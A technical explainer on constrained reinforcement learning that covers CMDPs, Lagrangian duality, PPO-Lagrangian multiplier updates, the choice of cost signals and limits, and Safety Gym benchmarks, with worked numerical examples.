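# Constrained PPO and safe actor-critic methods: enforcing cost limits during reinforcement learning

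## The constrained problem and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as a robot arm striking a person. The agent still tries to earn as much reward as it can, but it must keep the expected total cost under a limit the designer chooses.

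In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements, instead of subtracting a penalty for unsafe events from the reward and training as usual. They argued that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty produces which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for harm during training, even when the final behaviour is acceptable.

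### Policies, returns and the CMDP

A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy samples its action from these probabilities. The expected return J_r(π) is the average total reward under the policy. Researchers compute it as a sum over an episode of fixed length, as an average per step, or as a discounted sum in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The cost return J_c(π) is the same calculation with costs in place of rewards.

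A Markov decision process is an environment in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with its limit d. With a single cost the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy is called feasible if it meets the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP as having several reward functions, one that sets the objective and others that restrict what policies can do. Many theoretical papers instead write the restriction as a second reward that must stay above a threshold, and their results carry over once the signs are flipped.

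The limit applies to an expectation. A feasible policy may exceed d in some episodes, provided that other episodes bring the average down.

### A two-action example

The smallest case that shows the difficulties has one state and one decision per episode. The safe action gives reward 1 and cost 0. The risky action gives reward 3 and cost 10. The cost limit is 4.

Let p be the probability that the policy takes the risk. Then

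J_r = 1 + 2p and J_c = 10p

The limit requires 10p ≤ 4, so p can be at most 0.4. Reward rises with p, so the best policy takes the risk 40% of the time and gets a reward of 1.8. Always playing safe is also feasible, but it gets a reward of only 1 and uses none of the allowed cost. Always taking the risk gets a reward of 3 but exceeds the limit by 6.

The best policy here is random. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy among its best, but CMDPs generally require a random one. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their algorithms on a similar problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*: one action earns reward, the other earns the constrained quantity, and the best policy splits its choices 30 to 70. In our example, each risky episode costs 10, two and a half times the limit, but the policy is still feasible because the constraint applies only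 to the expected cost. A designer who cannot accept even one such episode needs a different constraint.

### How a policy learns: gradient, critic and clipping

In deep reinforcement learning a neural network with weights θ represents the policy. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, record what happened, and shift the weights so that actions which turned out well become more likely. The usual estimate of the direction of change is

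ĝ = average over steps t of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Â_t

The first factor is the change in the weights that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. The second, Â_t, estimates the advantage, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

In the two-action example, a policy that takes the risky action 40% of the time earns an average reward of 1.8. The risky action has a reward advantage of 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, and the safe action has one of −0.8. The average cost is 4, so their cost advantages are +6 and −4 respectively. A gradient computed from reward alone ignores these cost advantages, so it pushes the policy towards the risky action.

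To estimate advantages the agent needs to know what return to expect from each state. A separate network, the critic, learns this by regression on the returns observed so far, while the policy network is the actor. Constrained methods usually add a cost critic that predicts future cost in the same way. (Most implementations compute advantages with a technique known as generalised advantage estimation, which has a parameter that is also written λ. It has no connection with the multiplier λ introduced below.)

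Several gradient steps on one batch of data can carry the policy too far, because the batch describes the behaviour of the policy that gathered it. Trust-region methods respond with an explicit bound on how far an update may move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for something simpler and introduced PPO. Let ρ_t be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so that ρ_t starts at 1. PPO maximises

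L(θ) = average over t of min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.40 and the action had a positive advantage. The objective rises as the new policy makes the action more likely, but only up to 0.48, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage the incentive to suppress the action stops at 0.32. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If a good action has become less likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two and its gradient still pulls the probability back up.

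Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes without strictly limiting them, but it made a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best variant that penalized policy change instead of clipping. The version with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random, because its performance collapsed on one task. None of these tests involved a cost limit, and clipping discourages large changes in a single update whether they make the policy safer or more dangerous.

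### Where the data come from, and what the agent learns

PPO is on-policy. At each iteration it collects new data with the current policy, makes several passes over it, and then discards it. An off-policy method stores past experience and learns from all of it. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a tutorial page on kinds of algorithms, explains that each off-policy update can use data "collected at any point during training", however the agent was behaving at the time.

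Whether a method is value-based or actor-critic is a separate matter. A value-based method has no policy network; it learns the expected return of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic method trains a policy directly, with the critic's help. This difference matters in constrained problems because an agent that always takes its highest-valued action cannot reproduce the 40% mix in the example.

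People often run these two distinctions together, because the best-known value-based method, the deep Q-network (DQN), is off-policy and the best-known actor-critic method, PPO, is on-policy. All four combinations exist:

| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Sarsa | Q-learning, DQN |
| Actor-critic | PPO, A3C | DDPG, SAC |

Sarsa is an early algorithm that learns action values from the agent's current behaviour. The web page *Classification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* lists Sarsa and the actor-critic method A3C as on-policy, and DQN and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) as off-policy. Yet OpenAI's *Algorithms*, the overview of a teaching library, describes the library's implementations of PPO, DDPG and soft actor-critic (SAC) all as actor-critics. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise places PPO and SAC in one part and DQN in another.

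PPO differs from DQN both in discarding data and in having an actor. If constrained PPO needs more data than a constrained DQN, the cause may therefore be the discarded data rather than the actor. A fair test of either factor holds the other fixed, for example by comparing PPO with SAC, since both have an actor.

### The Lagrangian and the price of cost

None of the methods so far has any means of respecting a limit. The usual remedy comes from constrained optimisation. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective with a non-negative multiplier λ:

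L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Each unit of cost lowers the agent's score by the multiplier λ. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Any standard algorithm, including PPO, can do this.

In the example, with multiplier λ, the risky action is worth 3 − 10λ and the safe action is worth 1. The two are equal at λ = 0.2, so the agent should always take the risk when λ is lower and always play safe when it is higher. This value is also the reward the designer gains for each extra unit of permitted cost. Raising d from 4 to 5 lets the agent take the risk half the time and earn 2.0 instead of 1.8.

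Let D(λ) be the highest value the Lagrangian can reach for a given multiplier λ. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the best feasible return, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a feasible policy. The dual problem gives a general way to choose λ, which is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes this upper bound as low as possible. In the example, D(λ) equals 3 − 6λ below λ = 0.2 and 1 + 4λ above it. Its minimum is therefore at λ = 0.2, where D is 1.8, the same as the best feasible return.

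The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the true optimum. For many problems it is positive, so even the best Lagrange multiplier gives a bound that overestimates the achievable return. The gap is zero for convex problems, but the return is not a concave function of the policy, so the standard theory does not cover reinforcement learning. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps the cost return strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem also assumes that the policy can be chosen from all stochastic policies.

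The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Returns are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by a third policy. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit d, which is enough to make the duality gap zero. In the example, this function is 1 + 0.2d up to d = 10 and stays at 3 beyond that.

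Slater's condition also keeps the optimal λ finite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, state a bound that holds for any strictly feasible policy. The optimal λ is at most the return this policy gives up, compared with the best policy that meets the limit, divided by its margin under the limit. Always playing safe gives up 0.8 and has a margin of 4, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the optimal λ in this example.

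The assumption about policies is the one that holds least well in practice. For a network that can only approximate arbitrary policies, Paternain and colleagues bounded the gap by a quantity proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, so the gap is almost zero if the network is flexible enough. But they conceded that the networks in common use mostly output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, which makes them less flexible than the result requires. Uncertainty about the environment can also make the gap positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where this happens because the transition probabilities are known only to within a range. The gap shrinks to zero when the range closes to a point.

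### Why a zero gap does not make training settle

The theorem shows that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it does not provide a way to recover the optimal policy. At λ = 0.2 in the example, the Lagrangian is 1 + 2p − 0.2(10p − 4) = 1.8 for every p. All policies tie, including the one that always takes the risk and has a cost of 10, so the agent has no reason to move towards p = 0.4. If λ is slightly off, the agent moves towards p = 0 or p = 1, which starts the oscillation of λ during training.

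Two years after the duality theorem, the same four researchers showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that such ties are to be expected. At the optimal multiplier λ, every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian. But maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary problem, which always has a deterministic solution, so at least two policies must tie whenever the constrained problem requires a random policy. Their example is a patrol that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place. Choosing between the available moves by coin toss solves it, but no fixed pair of multipliers singles out that policy, because the optimal pair makes every policy equally good. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding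 the right λ reduces a CMDP to an ordinary problem.

Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ, and their classical guarantees cover averages rather than individual policies. In the patrol task, the policy kept switching between extremes that each failed the requirements, although the average over time met them. Deploying the last policy from training would therefore mean deploying one of the extremes. Lu and colleagues point out that the formal alternative, a mixture policy, requires storing every policy from the run and deploying one at random, and that any single draw may violate the limit badly.

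Theorists have since obtained guarantees for the final policy itself. They usually add small regularising terms to the Lagrangian, such as a bonus for randomness in the policy, so that a single stochastic policy maximises it. With such terms, Lu and colleagues proved that the last policy comes within ε of the optimum, in both reward and constraint, after a number of policy-gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Their proofs cover two classes, small problems whose states can be listed in a table and policies that are log-linear in fixed features, but not PPO with a deep network.

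## Choosing the cost signal and the limit

Before constrained training starts, the designer has to decide what counts as a cost, over what period to add it up, and how much to allow. The algorithm takes these choices as given, so a policy can meet its limit and still be dangerous if the cost leaves out a hazard or the limit is in the wrong unit.

### The case for a separate cost

Besides the difficulty of choosing a penalty in advance, Ray and colleagues gave an engineering reason for keeping the cost separate from the reward. Safety engineers try to keep a system away from the circumstances that lead to harm, but past some point, reducing exposure to those circumstances usually no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps trading reward for lower cost at the same rate, however low the cost already is.

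For underwater robots, the cost can be electrical power. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) compares three versions of PPO on three vehicles and four tasks. One ignored energy, one added a fixed-weight bonus for small thruster commands, and one limited average thruster power using a multiplier λ adjusted during training. The limit is set in watts, but the bonus weight has no physical unit, so the designer learns the resulting power only after training. The constrained version drew the least power in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task, 14% to 65% less than the version that ignored energy.

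The fixed weight did worst when a vehicle with tilting propellers had to hold its position. Power rose from 1,908 to 2,029 watts and the success rate fell from 71% to 18%. With the constraint, the same vehicle used 751 watts and succeeded 56% of the time, so the tight limit also lowered the success rate. The comparison somewhat favors the constraint, because the fixed-weight bonus depended on the size of the commands, while the constraint applied to power itself. Wang and colleagues point out that a constraint changes how the designer selects a trade-off between task and power, but not which trade-offs are possible.

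Critics of constrained training make the more basic objection that a separate cost only moves the problem from one function to another, since a badly designed cost can lead to unintended behavior just as a badly designed reward can. Ray and colleagues replied that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjectured that splitting the specification into what the agent should do and what it should not do would make it easier to learn, and that the second part would carry over between tasks. For example, a robot assembling a new product needs a new reward but can keep the same cost for striking a person.

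Some evidence now supports the first part of this reply. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a method that infers the cost from preferences. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the method reached a reward of 23.4 at a cost of 18.5, while PPO with access to the true cost reached 23.5 at 20.7. Another method for inferring costs reached a reward of only 5.8. The experimenters already knew how to write down the cost in these tests, so the results don't show that preferences would reveal a hazard nobody had thought of, which is what the critics worry about.

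### Safety Gym and its cost of 1 per unsafe step

Most later experiments use Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released in November 2019, or its successor Safety-Gymnasium. A robot moves around a cluttered area, and the layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. There are three robots. Point has one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg. Each robot can face three tasks:

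- In Goal, it moves to a marked position, and a new one appears each time it arrives.
- In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit.
- In Push, it moves a box into a marked area.

The dangers include hazards (circles on the ground that the robot should not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Level 0 of each task has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Names such as PointGoal1 combine robot, task and level. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in their experiments Ray and colleagues limited the expected undiscounted sum of costs to 25, which allows one unsafe step in 40 on average. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for this kind of research, keeps the limit of 25 and also applies it to running robots, which incur a cost of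 1 on every step above a speed threshold.

Under this cost, a step inside two hazards counts the same as a step inside one. In level 1 of the Goal task, the robot can knock over the vase without incurring any cost. Twenty-five brief crossings of a hazard's edge incur the same total cost as 25 consecutive steps in the middle of it. To address this last problem, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

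Some rules also depend on the order of events, such as waiting at a red light until it turns green. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A small automaton tracks each rule during the episode and issues a cost when the agent breaks it, and PPO then trains on these costs in the usual way. Each rule has a preset weight that sets the size of its cost. If the designer puts a single limit on the total cost, the agent can trade breaches of one rule for breaches of another at a rate set by the weights, so choosing the weights brings back the difficulty of choosing a penalty. A separate limit for each rule prevents this trade.

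### Discounted and undiscounted limits

Suppose a policy incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step. Over 1,000 steps the costs sum to 25. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the same costs sum to only about 2.5. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the general conversion for an episode of N steps:

discounted limit = cost per step × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

For long episodes γ^N is close to zero, so the limit is roughly the cost per step divided by 1 − γ. Here that is 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5.

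A designer who enforces the benchmark's limit of 25 on the discounted return therefore allows a cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 unsafe steps in an episode. The opposite mistake, enforcing 2.5 on the undiscounted sum, makes the limit ten times too strict. Lim and Yoo (2026) write in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that the limit "must be expressed on the same return scale" as the cost return. They add that many tasks set the limit on an undiscounted sum, although the theory usually uses a discounted one.

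The conversion also assumes that unsafe steps occur evenly through the episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps at the start have a discounted cost of about 22, but the same 25 at the end have a discounted cost of about 0.001. An agent can therefore take many unsafe steps late in the episode and add almost nothing to its discounted cost.

Whether a program has this problem depends on which cost it compares with the limit. According to Lim and Yoo, existing implementations commonly use measured costs from finished episodes, for which an undiscounted limit of 25 is correct. The cost critic normally learns a discounted return, so a method that compares the critic's prediction with the limit needs the converted limit. Removing the discount from the critic would end the mismatch, but it can make learning unstable. *SaFormer* (2023), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, reports that two baselines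 built on Q-learning became extremely unstable without discounting and produced policies that broke the limit.

When a fast simulator runs thousands of copies of the environment at once, the agent may update its policy every few steps, before any episode has finished, so there is no episode total to compare with the limit. When an episode does finish, its total includes costs from actions that older policies took. Lim and Yoo start groups of copies at different points in the episode, so that each batch of short segments covers all 1,000 steps, and add up the segments' costs to estimate the cost of a full episode.

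### What an expected limit permits

A policy that is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe on all 1,000 steps of the remaining one has an average cost of 1,000 / 40 = 25, which exactly meets the benchmark's limit. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode has the same average cost, so a multiplier that responds only to the average gets the same update from both.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost of the worst episodes. They trained five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, ran each final policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the ten most costly. These averages ranged from 110 to 455, against a limit of 25. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a trust-region method, was the clearest case of an average within the limit hiding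 much more costly episodes. On PointGoal1, its cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes, and it earned very little reward.

Two features of the set-up may affect these figures. Training lasted a million steps, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues used for the same robot. The evaluation also used each random policy's average action instead of sampling from the policy, and a policy run this way can behave quite differently.

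### Chance, tail and state-wise constraints

Several other constraints rule out some of what an expected limit allows. Let C be the total cost of one episode.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05. A common version limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1, it is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which Tetteh and Fleming measured. With α = 1, it is the average over all episodes.

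State-wise constraints apply to each step or state separately. A mild form requires the policy's expected cost to stay under a threshold in every state, while a strict form requires the cost of every action to stay under that threshold with probability 1.

The policy with one disastrous episode in 40 fares differently under each:

| Constraint | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average C ≤ 25 | met, at 25 |
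| Chance | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | met, at 0.025 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | average C over worst 10% ≤ 25 | broken, at 250 |
| State-wise | no unsafe step | broken |

A limit on expected cost suits harms that accumulate and average out, such as energy use or wear. It is also the easiest to train against, because the cost return has the same form as the reward return. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason why expected-cost limits are popular.

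A chance constraint suits events that are equally bad whenever they happen and however long they last. A drone that hits a wall has failed, however many steps it spends touching the wall. The constraint ignores severity, which is why the disastrous policy satisfies it. It is also harder to optimise, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed this expected number, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 keeps the probability at or below 5%, though it also rejects some policies that meet the chance constraint. The benchmark's limit of 25 gives no such protection, since a probability can never exceed 1.

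In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) handle the chance constraint directly by scoring each whole trajectory on whether it stayed safe throughout. They trained policies with PPO-style estimates and ran the policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

CVaR is the better choice when severity varies and a few terrible episodes matter more than many slightly bad ones. However, a CVaR limit may not be achievable at a useful level of reward. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on navigation tasks with many hazards, but reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. On several running tasks, they found policies that earned high reward with a safe tail.

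State-wise constraints suit cases where good behaviour at other times cannot make up for a violation, such as limits on the force applied to a person's arm or on a car's speed. The agent has to plan ahead to meet them, since a car heading for a wall at speed may have no safe action left. A designer can also derive state-wise constraints from a limit on an episode's total cost, because the total stays within the limit if each step's cost stays within the remaining allowance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining allowance and time to set a threshold for each action. Other methods include the remaining allowance in the state the agent observes. Wachi and colleagues note that the stricter guarantees of state-wise constraints usually bring lower reward.

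### How low to set the limit

*SB-TRPO* (2025) rejects positive limits such as 25 for critical applications, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. When the limit is zero, an expected limit gives the same protection as a strict state-wise one, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore means that practically every episode has a cost of zero.

A limit of zero is hard to train against, however. No policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-duality-gap theorem no longer applies. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym became unstable when the limit fell from 25 to 0, and didn't reach a reasonable reward. Even a moderate limit can be too tight for some tasks. With a uniform limit of 20, every method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning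 with Preference-based Constraint Inference* had a reward close to zero on Push and Button. The paper therefore normally sets a separate limit for each task, to keep comparisons between methods informative. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it gives no reason to think the resulting level of harm is acceptable.

### At the end of training or throughout

A limit may apply only to the final policy or to the whole of training. If the agent trains in a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, and *SB-TRPO* explicitly assumes this. An agent that learns on a real robot has to be safe during training too.

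Meeting a cost limit "throughout training" can have a weak or a strong meaning. The weak one requires the average cost over all training episodes to meet the limit, which Ray and colleagues check with the cost rate. With a limit of 25, a run that averages a cost of 160 over the first tenth of its episodes and 10 over the rest passes, since 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 10 = 25. The strong one, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts, requires every policy the agent executes to have an expected cost within the limit.

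An agent that knows nothing about its environment can hardly meet the strong requirement from the first episode. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore assumes that the agent starts with a policy strictly below the limit and knows that policy's expected cost. Mestres and colleagues proved a looser guarantee for their method. If the starting policy is safe, the violation stays, with high probability, below a bound that depends on the bias in the estimates and the number of episodes per update. If the starting policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that bound. The probability falls as the number of updates grows. Some of the assumptions behind the guarantee didn't hold in the robot experiments. Where they hold, a designer can meet the real limit throughout training by enforcing one that is lower by the size of the bound.

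## Training with PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

Once the designer has chosen the cost and the limit, PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier λ while the policy is still learning. Ray and colleagues created the method by combining PPO with the Lagrangian approach. It uses gradient ascent on the Lagrangian in the policy weights θ and gradient descent in λ. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), where J_c is the cost return and d is the limit. A descent step therefore raises λ when the cost return is above the limit and lowers it when the cost return is below. The policy step is ordinary PPO, except that the advantage includes cost.

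### One iteration

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost of the finished episodes. This gives the estimate Ĵ_c.
3. Use the two critics to compute a reward advantage Â_r and a cost advantage Â_c for every recorded step.
4. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where η is its learning rate.
5. Form the mixed advantage, (Â_r − λÂ_c) / (1 + λ).
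6. Make several passes of clipped PPO over the batch with the mixed advantage, and stop early if the policy has moved too far.
7. Fit the reward critic and the cost critic to the returns in the batch, then discard the batch.

The critics are updated last because a critic already trained on this batch would partly fit the random variation in the batch's returns, which would shrink the advantages.

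Take a Safety Gym robot with a limit of 25. The example configuration in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page of the OmniSafe library, collects 20,000 steps per iteration. That makes 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a run of 10 million steps has 500 iterations. Suppose that λ is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the 20 episodes have an average cost of 40. The new multiplier is

λ = 0.5 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65

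Now consider a recorded action with a reward advantage of 1.2 and a cost advantage of 2.0. Its mixed advantage under the old and the new multiplier is

(1.2 − 0.5 × 2.0) / 1.5 = +0.13

(1.2 − 0.65 × 2.0) / 1.65 = −0.06

PPO would have made this action more likely at the old λ, but makes it less likely at the new one. The mixed advantage changes sign at λ = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, which is the action's extra reward per unit of extra cost. An action with the same reward advantage but a cost advantage of only 1.0 still has a mixed advantage of +0.33 at the new λ, so the agent keeps taking risks that bring enough reward for their cost.

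Implementations differ on whether λ changes before or after the policy. OmniSafe's explanation puts the λ update after the policy update, but the list of function calls on the same page puts it before. Wang and colleagues update λ last, as do Zhang and colleagues. In the example, that order leaves λ at 0.5 for another round of PPO, so the costly action becomes more likely again before the penalty rises. Such delays contribute to the oscillation of λ. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which the agent sees through a camera, the constant adjustment of λ made the cost fluctuate and kept PPO-Lagrangian from consistently meeting its limit.

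The estimate Ĵ_c is also noisy. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 30 / √20 ≈ 6.7. This noise typically shifts the new λ by about 0.07, almost half of the increase in the example.

### Starting value, learning rate and cap

The starting value of λ determines what the agent learns first. If λ starts near zero, the agent learns the task but incurs a lot of cost until λ rises enough to discourage it. If λ starts large, the agent learns to avoid cost, which a navigating robot can do by standing still, and it may never explore enough to find the reward. OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small ones can lead to violations. A low starting value suits training in a simulator, where early violations harm nobody. SafePO, another library of safe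 training algorithms, starts λ at 0.001, according to its *Lagrangian Methods* documentation.

The right learning rate η for λ depends on how the program measures cost. When η is 0.01, an excess of 15 per episode changes λ by 0.15. If the program instead compared the average cost per step with a limit of 0.025, and left the critics unchanged, the same behaviour would exceed the limit by 0.015 and change λ by 0.00015. The designer would have to make η 1,000 times larger to change λ by the same amount as before.

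How quickly λ changes also depends on the optimiser. SafePO uses a learning rate of 0.035 with Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. The first step is therefore about 0.035 whether the cost exceeds the limit by 15 or by 150, and λ needs roughly 15 iterations of steady violation to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. With an excess of 15, a plain gradient step at the same rate would add 0.525. Adam keeps one bad batch from changing λ too much, but it also slows the response to a real, large violation.

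The simplest way to keep λ from going negative is the max(0, ·) in step 4. Some programs instead adjust an unrestricted number x and compute λ from it, either with the softplus function, λ = log(1 + e^x), or with the exponential, λ = e^x, which amounts to working with the logarithm of λ. Both are always positive. But a gradient step on x is proportional to the slope of λ at x, and the resulting change in λ is proportional to that slope again. One plain gradient step with η = 0.01 and an excess of 15 has these results:

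| Parameterisation | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| λ itself, cut off at 0 | 0.65 | 0.151 |
| Softplus | 0.524 | 0.001 |
| Logarithm | 0.539 | 0.001 |

If λ starts low, the two smooth versions hardly change it unless an optimiser such as Adam enlarges the step. Updating the logarithm of λ suits problems where the designer does not know whether the right λ is nearer 0.01 or 10, because each update changes λ by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm with a floor and a cap, and start λ at the floor.

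A cap on λ helps when the agent cannot meet the limit. Without one, λ keeps rising as long as the violation lasts, and the reward eventually has almost no influence on the policy. But if the cap is below the optimal λ, the penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. In the two-action example, the optimal λ was 0.2, so with a cap of 0.1 the agent would always take the risk, however long it trained. A designer who knows of a policy that stays strictly below the limit can avoid this by setting the cap above Ding and colleagues' bound on the optimal λ.

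### Mixing the two advantages

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the mixed advantage into a weighted average of Â_r and −Â_c, with weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the costly action in the example has a mixed advantage of −1.68 instead of −16.8. The division never changes the sign, so PPO still raises or lowers the probability of the same actions. It reduces the size of the gradient, which would otherwise grow with λ and push the policy hardest when the penalty is already severe.

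If Adam also updates the policy, the division has an effect mainly while λ is changing quickly, because Adam cancels most of any constant factor. The division also matters if the objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, since a large undivided penalty would outweigh the bonus.

Many PPO implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. In PPO-Lagrangian the designer can do this before or after mixing, and the order changes what λ means. Suppose that in one batch the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and the cost advantages one of 0.5. Ignoring the means, which are normally close to zero, normalising each first gives

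Â_r / 2 − λ Â_c / 0.5 = ½ (Â_r − 4λ Â_c)

The agent therefore trains with a multiplier four times the nominal one. In general, the effective multiplier is λσ_r/σ_c, where σ_r and σ_c are the two standard deviations. This makes the method independent of units, which helps when the reward is a small number and the cost is in watts. But σ_c usually falls as unsafe steps become rare, so the penalty can grow as the agent becomes safer, even if λ stays the same.

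Normalising after mixing preserves the trade-off that λ sets, so a designer who wants to read λ as the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost should normalise then. This order also makes the division by 1 + λ redundant, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. OmniSafe has separate switches for standardising the reward advantage and the cost advantage. FSRL, a third library, turns on both advantage normalisation and rescaling by default.

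Wang and colleagues subtract the limit from the power at every step before computing the cost advantage. They write that this makes the advantage positive when the policy is over budget. But with an accurate critic and episodes of fixed length, the subtraction doesn't change the advantage, because the critic learns to predict the shifted costs and the constant cancels when the algorithm compares an action with the policy's average. The shift can matter early in training, before the critic has learned it, or when an action can end the episode.

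### What clipping leaves open

PPO clips the probability ratio of each sampled action as before, but uses the mixed advantage instead of the reward advantage. Clipping limits how much PPO can increase its objective by changing the probabilities of the sampled actions, but it doesn't limit the new policy's cost.

The clipped objective does not compare that cost with the limit. An action with a reward advantage of 4 and a cost advantage of 5 has a mixed advantage of +0.45 at λ = 0.65, so PPO makes the action more likely even though the policy is already over the limit.

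Changes within the clipping range can also add up over a long episode. Suppose a policy enters a hazard with probability 0.025 on each step, and an update raises this to 0.03. The ratio is 1.2, still within the range, but the expected cost over 1,000 steps rises from 25 to 30. The increase is steeper when the danger lies at the end of a sequence of actions. If each of five actions becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 2.5 times as likely.

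Because all actions share the same network weights, updates meant for other actions can also push the ratio outside the clipping range. Clipping does not apply to states outside the batch.

Early stopping also checks the overall change in the policy. During the passes over the batch, the program estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies, and stops when it exceeds a target. Ray and colleagues used this instead of the other regularisers usually found in PPO implementations. FSRL's default target is 0.02. For a choice between two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.40 to 0.48 gives a divergence of 0.013, so a move to the edge of the clipping range can still pass this check. Because the estimate is an average over the recorded states, a large change in a few dangerous states may barely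 affect it.

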